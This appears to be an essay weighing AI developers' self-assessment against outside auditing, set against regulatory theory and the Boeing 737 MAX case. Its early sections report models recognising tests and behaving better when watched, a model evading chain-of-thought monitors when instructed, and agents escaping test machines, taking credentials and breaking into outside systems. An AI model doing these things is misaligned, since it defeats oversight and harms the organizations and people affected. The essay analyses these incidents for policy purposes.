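Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one test and one real interaction, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with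 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the human comparison group.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment.

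*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, found causal evidence that the models it examined acted covertly less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test. A good test result may therefore partly reflect the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

Models can also mistake real systems for a test. In Anthropic's incidents, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, and they mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. So a model may behave better than usual when it suspects a test, but worse when it wrongly believes it is in one.

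#### Reading the model's reasoning

An auditor can examine more than a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers or acts. A model might complete a task normally while its notes show that it considered cheating. Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by watching a model, including by reading these notes.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card calls the change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over what it writes in its notes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

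Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

METR had explained in June why such a result is hard to interpret. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught it and would presumably catch worse. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

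Better behaviour is probably the main reason for the drop in flags, since nobody told Astra to hide anything in the simulation. But the drop cannot prove that Astra behaved better, because a model that hid its misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags.

Giving outsiders more access would not solve this problem. OpenAI already has Astra's weights, training records and notes, and it has concluded that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading the notes. It now monitors Astra whenever outside customers let the model use tools. Like the measurements on the road, this monitoring provides evidence from real use, but only after release.

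### Honest statements that would have been wrong

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI found out late that their models had entered other organizations' systems.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the affected organization learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models got into the systems of three organizations | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July |
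| An OpenAI agent reached non-public Medicare statistics in Australia | 18 June | 11 August | OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack itself on 16 July |

Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In the most serious of the Claude incidents, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another model, Mythos 5, published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

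Suppose an Anthropic officer had signed a statement on 1 July that none of the company's models had entered an outside organization's systems without permission since January. The statement would have been false, but she could have signed it honestly. According to Anthropic, neither the company nor Irregular, the partner that ran the test environments, knew that the machines had internet access.

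It is less clear whether she would have been careful enough. Anthropic accepts that it could have checked the internet connections before the tests began, watched the logs as the tests ran and read the transcripts more thoroughly. A lawyer could argue either side under a rule like SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The same sentence from an OpenAI officer would also have been false, because of the Medicare incident. OpenAI did not know about that incident on 1 July, but it had an earlier warning. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that an internal team noticed in late May that models in testing had reached the open internet. An officer who had heard this would have had good reason to investigate before signing. If she had not heard, the company would have had a reporting problem, and internal audit can fix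 that much more easily than it can find an incident nobody has noticed.

METR and OpenAI each published a statement around that time that was narrower than the officer's. On 26 June METR praised OpenAI's monitoring of its internal deployments for bringing incidents to light. The praise may have been fair for the incidents OpenAI had found, but the Medicare incident was already eight days old and nobody at either organization knew about it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, states that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". That sentence is about three models OpenAI was releasing, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the Medicare incident involved an unreleased model. The incident therefore does not make the sentence false, but a reader who took the sentence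 as a verdict on OpenAI's work in general would have been badly misled.

A company can also be slow to report an incident it has already found. OpenAI had known about the Medicare incident for a month when it emailed a publicly listed government address. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

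#### Alerts that staff misread

A company can also collect the right evidence and misread it. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this in about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

OpenAI then looked for similar cases and found some whose severity its monitoring had underrated, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. When an agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, the company had sometimes assumed that it had failed to get out. An auditor who counted only the severe alerts would have missed these cases.

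By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for more such activity, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The company expected the review to take months, and Kwon said it would go back to November 2025. Someone could therefore sign a statement about the first half of 2026 and learn only much later that it was wrong.

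An officer can reduce this risk by certifying what a search covered and found, instead of certifying that no incidents occurred. The statement "We reviewed 141,006 runs by this method and found six" stays true if a later search finds a seventh, and an auditor can repeat the review.

### Claims that are easy to audit

Suppose the company promises in Tern's framework that an outside team will attack the filters for three weeks before release. To verify this, an auditor could read the contract, check the dates in the access logs and call the team. She could also compare digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's contents, to confirm that the team attacked the version of Tern that the company released. She would not need to understand how Tern works, and a second auditor should reach the same answer.

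An auditor can check whether a company kept many of the promises in its framework, such as cutting off departing employees' access to the weights, publishing a change within 30 days or sending the board a report before a release. The audit would confirm only that the company did these things. It could confirm that a team spent three weeks attacking a system, for example, but an unskilled team might find nothing even if the system had flaws. Still, a developer that cannot show that it ran its tests gives outsiders little reason to believe the results it reports.

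Some of the risks that are hardest to audit have a part that is easy to check. Nobody could have predicted exactly what Claude would do if it reached the internet during a hacking test, but an auditor could have tried to open an outside website from one of the test machines. At Anthropic, that might have revealed the open connection within minutes. It probably would not have helped at OpenAI, whose models got out in July through a previously unknown software flaw. An auditor there could have found every connection closed and certified in good faith that the machines were sealed.

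## The case for self-assessment

An outside auditor who certified those sealed machines would have been just as wrong as OpenAI, and would probably have known less about them than the engineers who built them. People who favour self-assessment argue first that developers know the most about their own models. They also argue that fixed government rules would soon be out of date, and that few outsiders can assess models yet. They add that when a developer publishes its assessment and can be penalised for lying in it, courts, investors and staff can hold the developer to what it wrote. They conclude that developers should assess their models first, and that governments should concentrate on checking those assessments.

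### Developers know the most about their models

In their Carnegie Endowment study, lead writer Scott Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors base their "trust but verify" position partly on this premise. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), a study of food safety, chemical accidents and pollution, similarly assumes that a company can usually work out how to prevent a harm more easily than the government can. People at Tern's developer know what data they trained the model on, which tests went badly the first time and which engineer doubts the filters. An examiner who arrives two weeks before the release has to find all of this out.

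But a company may not disclose what it knows. Coglianese and Lazer accept that companies have no motive of their own to do so, or to pay for protecting the public. Sometimes the company itself doesn't know. OpenAI, for example, learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

Supporters can reply that a duty to assess makes companies look for risks they would otherwise have no commercial reason to study. Only Anthropic and its testing partner could search Anthropic's test runs for break-ins, but Anthropic did so only after OpenAI's disclosure. The reply is strongest if the law requires developers to search regularly, so that searches do not depend on a competitor's disclosure.

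### Fixed rules go out of date

A law passed in 2023 might have specified exactly how developers should test a chatbot's answers to dangerous questions, but it would probably have missed agents that break out of their test machines. Ziosi and her co-authors describe this as an "evidence dilemma," in which a government may lock in a bad policy if it acts early or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. They see SB 53 partly as a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

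Developers like this premise too. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of prescriptive technical mandates. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House on similar grounds. It thinks detailed rules made in advance tend to harm innovation, and it likes that companies can choose their own auditors without a government licensing scheme.

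But the premise that rules age quickly is much stronger for test methods and capability thresholds than for basic precautions. It would have been good advice in 2023, and still is, to check that test machines cannot reach the internet and to tell an organization promptly if your model has broken into its systems.

A supporter can concede this and still leave most of the details to companies, as American food law does. A meat plant must identify the points in its process where it can control a hazard, set its own limit for each, monitor those limits and correct any failure. It doesn't need the government to approve its plan, but it breaks the law if it ships contaminated meat, however good the plan looked. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, since it lets California punish a developer for ignoring its framework or misleading the public, but not simply for releasing a dangerous model.

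### Few outsiders can do the work yet

Even people who want outside checks often accept this premise. Ziosi and her co-authors say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed that private bodies certify developers. When a reader of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, objected that no existing safety assessment was good enough to support a certificate, Ball largely agreed, though he expected the field to be more mature in a year or so. Another reader pointed out that most standards could support only an audit of a company's procedures.

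Weak science handicaps the developer as well. If there is no agreed way to measure long-range autonomy, the developer's own staff don't have one either, even if they have more data. Self-assessment may also contribute to the shortage of examiners, since few people will train for a job that no company has to pay for. Developers also recruit from the small group of outside experts. Since working on the Carnegie study, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI. Another of the study's writers, Michael Chen, has joined the state government, at California's Office of Emergency Services.

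The best defense of self-assessment is that it is temporary. The Carnegie study says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and Illinois gives examiners until 2028 to prepare for its audit requirement. Supporters who make this argument have to accept more outside assessment as outsiders become more capable. An ordinary auditor can already check a contract or an access log, so they have to accept outside checks of those now.

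### A public statement leaves a record

In support of the White House commitments, the Cato Institute argues that if companies have to show that their safety processes are sound and an auditor examines the claim, a court can later tell a reckless company from one that had a true accident or followed best practices that had a blind spot. The FTC could also act against a company that broke its public promise.

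Employees may benefit most from the record. An engineer at Tern's developer who thinks the biology trial was rushed has only an opinion until the company announces that the trial was complete. He can then point to that statement and show the Attorney General why it is false. Investors can compare the same statement with the prospectus. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies in part on the claim that the company failed to follow its own policies.

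Most of these uses come after the harm, too late to help the victims of a pandemic. The record might still deter a company in advance, but Ball doubts that fear of lawsuits does much to prevent catastrophes. A big enough disaster would bankrupt most developers, and he says there is evidence from other industries that companies tend to ignore risks of that size. The record also covers only companies that make statements. Cato itself asks what would happen if a new frontier developer never signed the White House commitments.

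This objection is only partly right. A fine for a false statement does not depend on a disaster, and an employee can report the statement before the model is released. SB 53 also applies to developers based on the computing power they use, whether or not they have signed anything. But a company can still protect itself by writing less.

### Company rules with public enforcement

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the idea of enforced self-regulation. A company writes safety rules to suit its own circumstances, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff then enforce the rules, and the head of compliance must tell the regulator if managers overrule her. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

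Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted regulators to start with persuasion and, if a company did not cooperate, move up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of its licence. Persuasion works better when the company knows that refusing will lead to tougher measures.

California has adopted about half of this scheme. Developers write their own rules and the state can punish them for violations, but nobody has to approve the rules first. If Tern's chief executive overruled her safety lead, the lead would not have to tell the state, although SB 53 would protect the lead if he or she chose to report a violation.

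Coglianese and Lazer's management-based regulation is a broader category that includes schemes of this kind. They compare it with two more familiar types of rule:

- A technology-based rule tells a company what equipment or method to use, such as a particular filter on a chimney.
- A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum amount of smoke, and lets the company decide how to achieve it.
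- A management-based rule makes the company analyse its own risks and plan how to control them.

A performance rule works well if the government can measure the result cheaply, as it can in a car crash test. A technology rule works well if companies operate in similar ways and their methods change slowly, because one good method will suit nearly all of them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation makes the most sense when neither condition holds. The company then knows much more than the government, and it may follow its own rules more willingly because its managers find them reasonable.

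They warn that these benefits are only potential. The regulator still has to set criteria for a good plan and make sure companies carry out the expensive parts. Otherwise a company can produce an impressive document and carry on as before.

American chemical regulation shows how much checking self-certification can involve. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the United States required companies that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process and write procedures to prevent it. They must certify those procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years. Under a related rule, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can inspect a plant unannounced to see whether the company is following its own plan.

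### A lower fine for owning up

A regulator that relies on companies' reports needs them to report their own failures. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows mathematically how a regulator can reward violators for reporting themselves without encouraging more violations.

Suppose 100 companies have each promised to run a safety test. Skipping the test is worth a different amount to each company. The state inspects 20 companies at random, at a cost of $50,000 each, and fines each inspected company $1 million if it skipped its test. A company that skips the test faces a 20 percent chance of a $1 million fine, or $200,000 on average. If it cares only about the average cost, it will skip the test when doing so is worth more than $200,000. Say skipping is worth more than that to 30 companies.

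Now suppose the state fines any company that confesses before an inspection only $200,000. In Kaplow and Shavell's notation, the fine for confessing is *r* = *ps*, where *p* is the chance of an inspection and *s* is the full fine. Skipping the test still costs $200,000, so the same 30 companies skip it. But they now gain nothing by hiding it, and the state could give them a reason to confess by lowering the fine for confessing by a dollar. The state then has to inspect only a fifth of the other 70.

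| | Full fine only | Lower fine for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that skip the test | 30 | 30 |
| Companies inspected | 20 | 14 |
| Cost of inspections | $1 million | $700,000 |
| Skipped tests the state learns about | 6 on average | 30 |
| Fines collected | $6 million on average | $6 million |

The state saves $300,000 without weakening deterrence. For AI, the larger gain may be that the state learns of about 24 more skipped tests (fourth row) and can ask for them to be run before anyone gets hurt.

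The result depends on the threat of inspection. In the example, all 14 inspections find nothing because every guilty company has already confessed. A legislator might conclude that the inspections are a waste of money and cut them to one or two a year. Companies that skipped the test and kept quiet would then face an average fine of only about $20,000, so they would stop confessing and paying $200,000, and more companies would skip the test.

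Inspectors can also make mistakes. If they miss half of the skipped tests they look for, the expected fine falls to $100,000, and the fine for confessing has to fall with it. This weakens deterrence, but no more than it would without confessions. Kaplow and Shavell show that errors make self-reporting more valuable, because the state needs more inspections to restore deterrence and so saves more each time a company confesses.

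The assumption that a company knows what it did fits AI worst. A company knows whether it skipped a test, but it may not know that one of its agents got into a government database. With the fine for confessing set at $200,000, confessing costs a developer as much on average as staying ignorant, so it gains nothing by paying to search for such incidents. The state would do better to make searching a separate duty and punish companies that don't do it than to offer a bigger discount for confessing, which would make the original violation cheaper.

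None of the three state AI laws sets a fixed penalty reduction for a company that reports its own breach. An attorney general can choose to seek a smaller penalty, but a developer deciding whether to report a breach cannot rely on that.

### What happened when companies had to plan

The best evidence on management-based regulation comes from pollution control. In the 1990s, fourteen American states passed laws that made factories study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that plants covered by these laws reduced their reported toxic releases by more than plants elsewhere. The covered plants were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical.

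The result is striking because some of the laws were weak. Massachusetts, for example, required a state-authorized planner to certify each factory's plan, but the factory did not have to carry it out and the public could not read it. Having to study the problem seems to have changed what some managers did.

The data on chemical releases can mislead because a factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount in a year. With a threshold of 10,000 pounds, a factory that cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 can disappear from the records while releasing almost as much as before. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on research the agency funded, says that this effect may account for up to 40 percent of the apparent fall in releases in Massachusetts. Ranking factories into quarters by reported releases could put them in the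 wrong quarter 45 percent of the time.

The thresholds also applied to factories in states without planning laws, so Bennear's comparison should remove some of the distortion, but not all of it if planning laws gave factories an extra reason to get below the thresholds. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the same kind of law, adds that closer monitoring can raise or lower the releases that factories report, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. AI incident reports have the same weakness. If reports fall after a new law, developers may have had fewer incidents, or they may have narrowed what they call an incident.

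A factory that uses less of a toxic chemical also spends less on buying and disposing of it, so planning can reveal changes that pay for themselves. Some AI safeguards also benefit the developer commercially, since customers don't want agents that break into other people's systems. But a filter on biology questions annoys legitimate researchers, and another month of testing delays revenue. Requiring developers to write a plan is less likely to get them to adopt those measures.

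### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether companies' compliance improved after they committed to regulating themselves. They followed American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Under an EPA policy, a company could reduce its fines by finding, disclosing and correcting its own violations, much as in Kaplow and Shavell's model. Short and Toffel treated participation in this policy as a commitment to self-regulate.

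Companies were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators were closely watching both them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings are compatible because a company can expect regular inspections and still join a programme because it wants to. A company that joins only to escape a threatened fine may lose interest once the threat has passed.

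Companies with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promise, so self-regulation worked worst for the companies that most needed to improve. Because companies chose whether to take part, the study cannot fully separate the effect of regulators' attention from differences between the companies. Still, Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

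### Whether the conditions hold for frontier AI

These studies identify conditions under which self-assessment should work. Frontier AI meets most of the conditions that make other kinds of regulation difficult, but few of the conditions that lead companies to assess themselves honestly.

| Condition | Source | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is hard to measure | Coglianese and Lazer; EPA | Yes |
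| Companies differ, or their technology changes quickly | Coglianese and Lazer; EPA | The technology changes quickly, but the leading developers are fairly similar |
| The extent of the risk is uncertain | EPA | Yes |
| A company that hides a violation has a real chance of getting caught | Kaplow and Shavell | Unknown, and probably low for most violations |
| Companies know when they have broken the rules | Kaplow and Shavell | For skipped tests, yes; for what their agents do, not always |
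| Regulators watch companies and their competitors closely | Short and Toffel | Not routinely in the United States |
| Companies make the commitment without an explicit threat | Short and Toffel | Yes for the first frameworks, no for those that SB 53 requires |
| Companies have a good record of compliance | Short and Toffel | The record is short and disputed |

The condition about differences between companies matters less for AI than it did for pollution. No regulator could learn enough about 31,000 factories to write a separate rule for each one. But METR's comparison of safety frameworks covered only twelve developers, and a government could afford a permanent team of specialists for each. Developers know more than governments partly because governments have spent so little on studying them.

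The most important missing condition is close monitoring by regulators. The investigations of 2026 have increased scrutiny of Anthropic and OpenAI, but they followed serious incidents and could end in a settlement. Short and Toffel's finding also applies to competitors, and a developer that hasn't yet been caught may have little contact with its regulator. SB 53 gives no agency the right to visit a developer's office and ask for proof that it ran the tests it promised. EPA inspectors can do this at a chemical plant without waiting for an accident.

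## The case against self-assessment

A developer that no inspector visits can still assess itself honestly. Critics of self-assessment reply that it has too little reason to, and their argument has four premises:

1. A developer gains from a favourable verdict on its own model.
2. Outsiders seldom find out when a verdict was false or careless.
3. If they do find out, the penalty is small beside the gain.
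4. The harm may be irreversible, so punishing the developer afterwards cannot repair it.

If all four premises are true, a government that relies on developers' self-assessments may not learn that one is wrong until a catastrophe occurs. But each premise faces a serious objection, and some withstand their objections better than others.

### When a false certificate pays

Suppose Tern's team has not finished the biology trial. The chief executive can delay the launch or falsely certify that the trial is complete. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, the company weighs its gain against the average penalty. If *G* is the gain from the false certificate, *p* the chance that somebody detects and punishes it, and *S* the penalty, a company that cares only about its average profit will issue the certificate when

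*G* > *pS*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching on time is worth $500 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent. For honesty to be the better choice, the penalty must be at least $500 million divided by 0.1, or $5 billion.

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If a company gained $500 million from a violation and had a 10 percent chance of being caught, its expected penalty would be $100,000. Even if detection were certain, the company would keep $499 million. At a 10 percent chance of detection, it would take $5 billion in penalties to offset the gain, and the state would have to prove 5,000 separate violations to reach that amount.

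| Law | Maximum penalty | Average cost at a 10% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to deter a $500 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | Even 100% is too low |
| New York RAISE Act, one repeat violation, from 2027 | $3 million | $300,000 | Even 100% is too low |
| EU AI Act, for a company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $60 million | 83% |

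The formula assumes that a company keeps its gain even when it gets caught. If a court also took back the $500 million, the necessary penalty would fall only to $4.5 billion, because nine times out of ten there would be no court case.

### Reputation, staff and lawsuits

Fines are only part of what a dishonest company can lose. The failures behind two 737 MAX crashes led to the grounding of Boeing's best-selling jet and billions of dollars in losses (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). A company that expects to be in business for decades therefore gains more from accurate verdicts than from favourable ones, which makes the first premise look too simple. Developers sometimes reach verdicts they would rather avoid, as Anthropic did when it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having crossed its CB-1 threshold.

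But that verdict did not stop the release, and a verdict that would cost the developer a year's revenue would test its honesty more. Companies in the same industry also partly share a reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. If Tern helped someone start an epidemic, the public might turn against every AI company. Tern's developer would bear only part of that loss, although it had kept all the revenue from launching early.

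The second premise has to account for employees who might report the developer. Suppose 50 people know that the trial is unfinished, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The penalty needed to deter a $500 million gain then falls from $5 billion to just under $800 million. A developer that employs hundreds of people who care about safety would find it hard to keep a large conspiracy going.

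If only five people know, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Employees may also hold shares that a scandal would make worthless, or wait for somebody else to go first. They cannot report a mistake that nobody has noticed. Their reports would be more useful if somebody had a duty to follow them up. ARI proposes that a whistleblower's disclosure could prompt a special examination of the developer.

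A defender of self-assessment can object to the third premise that developers face lawsuits as well as fines, and might lose everything they own after a disaster. Lawsuits would add a great deal to the penalty, but only in the rare cases where somebody had already been harmed. If the unfinished trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster, and the company would then lose $50 billion, its average loss is $50 million, a tenth of what it gains by launching on time.

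### How a race raises the gain

A company's gain from launching on time depends on what its competitors do. Suppose that a month's delay costs Tern's developer $100 million if its main competitor also waits, because most customers will still be there. If the competitor launches, customers move to its model, and the delay costs $500 million.

If the penalty for a false certificate is $2 billion and the chance of detection is 10 percent, lying costs $200 million on average. If the competitor waits, lying gains only $100 million, so honesty is the better choice. If the competitor launches on a false certificate, lying gains $500 million and becomes the better choice. The competitor faces the same sums, so each company will be honest or cheat according to what it expects the other to do. A penalty that works in a calm market can therefore fail in a race, even if neither company has become greedier.

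Fixed costs also make waiting more expensive. The opinion piece in Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part is roughly $3.5 billion a month, which the company would owe even during a pause. A pause would not waste all of that, since the company could use some of the computing for safety research or for models already released. But executives who have signed such contracts have a much stronger reason to find that the next model is ready.

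Racing helps honesty in one way, by giving developers a motive to expose their competitors. But they rarely have the evidence, because records such as the log of an abandoned biology trial are on the competitor's computers.

### When the harm is larger than the company

The usual objection to the fourth premise is that the prospect of paying for an epidemic could make a developer more careful beforehand, even though a court cannot bring back the victims. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows why this works badly when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they cannot pay the rest.

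Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in assets and Tern could cause $1 trillion of harm. Better filters would cost $200 million and cut the chance of that disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. That reduction is worth $1 billion to society on average, so the company should buy the filters. But under strict liability, which makes a company pay for any harm it causes, the developer can lose at most its $50 billion. The reduction is therefore worth only $50 million to the developer, so it won't buy the filters.

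Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company that took proper care pays nothing. If a court would regard the better filters as proper care, buying them removes the company's liability. Without them, it faces a 1 percent chance of losing $50 billion, or $500 million on average, so spending $200 million now makes sense. But an AI company has to guess what a court will later consider proper care. If it thinks the court would also accept weaker filters as proper care, it loses this reason to buy the better ones.

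Insurance could help, because lower premiums for better filters would give the company a reason to install them. But a company that cannot pay for the full harm has little reason to buy full cover, because much of the premium would cover losses it would never have paid itself. Governments can make insurance compulsory. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) finds that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful the company is and to weaken it when they cannot. An insurer could check a factory for sprinklers much more easily than it could check that a model is not hiding its abilities.

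These limits do not settle the argument for government rules. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers' greater knowledge of their models favours leaving precautions to them, but they might cause harm they could never pay for, which is a reason to check their work before a release.

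The fourth premise is also true of only some AI risks. When AI agents broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, the companies could stop the agents, notify the victims and pay compensation. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread, or be sure of recovering every copy of stolen model weights. A regulator could reasonably accept self-certification for the first kind of accident, with penalties afterwards, but not for biological risks or the security of model weights. For imminent dangers, ARI would let senior federal officials order an immediate halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

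### Honest people and convenient conclusions

The formula describes someone who knows the certificate is false and weighs the risk of getting caught. But many wrong verdicts probably come from people who believe them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Someone who wants a particular answer examines the evidence against it more critically than the evidence for it.

Suppose Tern is dangerous, and each run of a biology test has an independent 30 percent chance of missing this. Whenever a run detects the danger, an engineer points out a plausible flaw in the setup and the team runs the test again, stopping at the first clean result or after three runs. The chance of getting a clean result is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, more than twice the error rate of a single run. Nobody needs to lie to get this result, and each criticism of a failed run may be fair, but the team doesn't look as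 hard for flaws in a run that Tern passes.

An experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) suggests how strong this tendency can be. They gave students the evidence from a real lawsuit about a road accident, assigned them to the plaintiff's or defendant's side, and offered them money for accurately predicting the judge's award. The plaintiffs predicted higher awards than the defendants did, although both had read the same evidence. The gap was much smaller among students who learned their side only after reading it. A developer's test team, like the students who knew their side beforehand, knows from the start which result would please the company.

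Penalties for false statements barely affect sincere errors. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and perjury requires a knowing falsehood. More importantly, a safety lead who believes her certificate is accurate does not think she is risking a penalty. Raising the fine from $1 million to $5 billion would frighten a liar, but this safety lead would still sign. Penalties for carelessness could make her check more thoroughly, if a court could tell a careless judgement from a reasonable one that turned out badly.

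The company could instead remove some of the opportunities for bias by announcing in advance that it will run the test three times and publish every result. The team could still argue that a failed run was flawed, but readers would see both the failure and the excuse. If the company then hid a run, it would have made an ordinary false statement, and an auditor could find the hidden run in the logs.

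### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly passengers in a new type of aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design. The agency has long let manufacturers' employees do part of this work. Boeing paid its "authorized representatives", but they acted for the FAA when they checked that the company's designs met federal requirements.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation. Democratic staff wrote it, so it is formally a partisan document, but much of it rests on Boeing's own emails and test records.

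Boeing was under great pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It gave the 737 larger engines, whose position affected the aircraft's stability, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. On both flights that crashed, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

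#### What the regulator did not hear

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about this result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

The next year, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 another representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that vulnerability.

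In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a change that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not learn about the more powerful version until after the first crash. Investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the change and the request.

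The representatives had reason to be cautious. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Staff did speak out, but that was not enough. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme about safety in June 2018, and five weeks later urged him in person to consider halting production. Boeing kept increasing production, and the first aircraft crashed three months after the meeting.

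Boeing legally withheld some information from the FAA, including the simulator result, and both organizations have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. An investigator who asked only about compliance might therefore have approved the process that produced the aircraft.

#### What changed afterwards

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and can push the nose down only once each time it activates, and pilots must train for it in a simulator. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can act on the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the manufacturers' employees who work on its behalf, gives them advisers within the agency, and can penalize supervisors who interfere with them. It must also check a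 manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of certain critical systems.

Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not easily replace the engineers who do the work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against the representatives, for instance through their pay.

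In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Of that, $243.6 million was a fine, which prosecutors based on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to be caught. The whole settlement was about ten times the saving, which would be enough to deter a company with a 10 percent chance of being caught. But most of the money was compensation for airlines and the victims' families. Without the crashes there would probably have been no prosecution, and the directors' settlement with Boeing's shareholders also came only after people had died.

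#### How far the comparison goes

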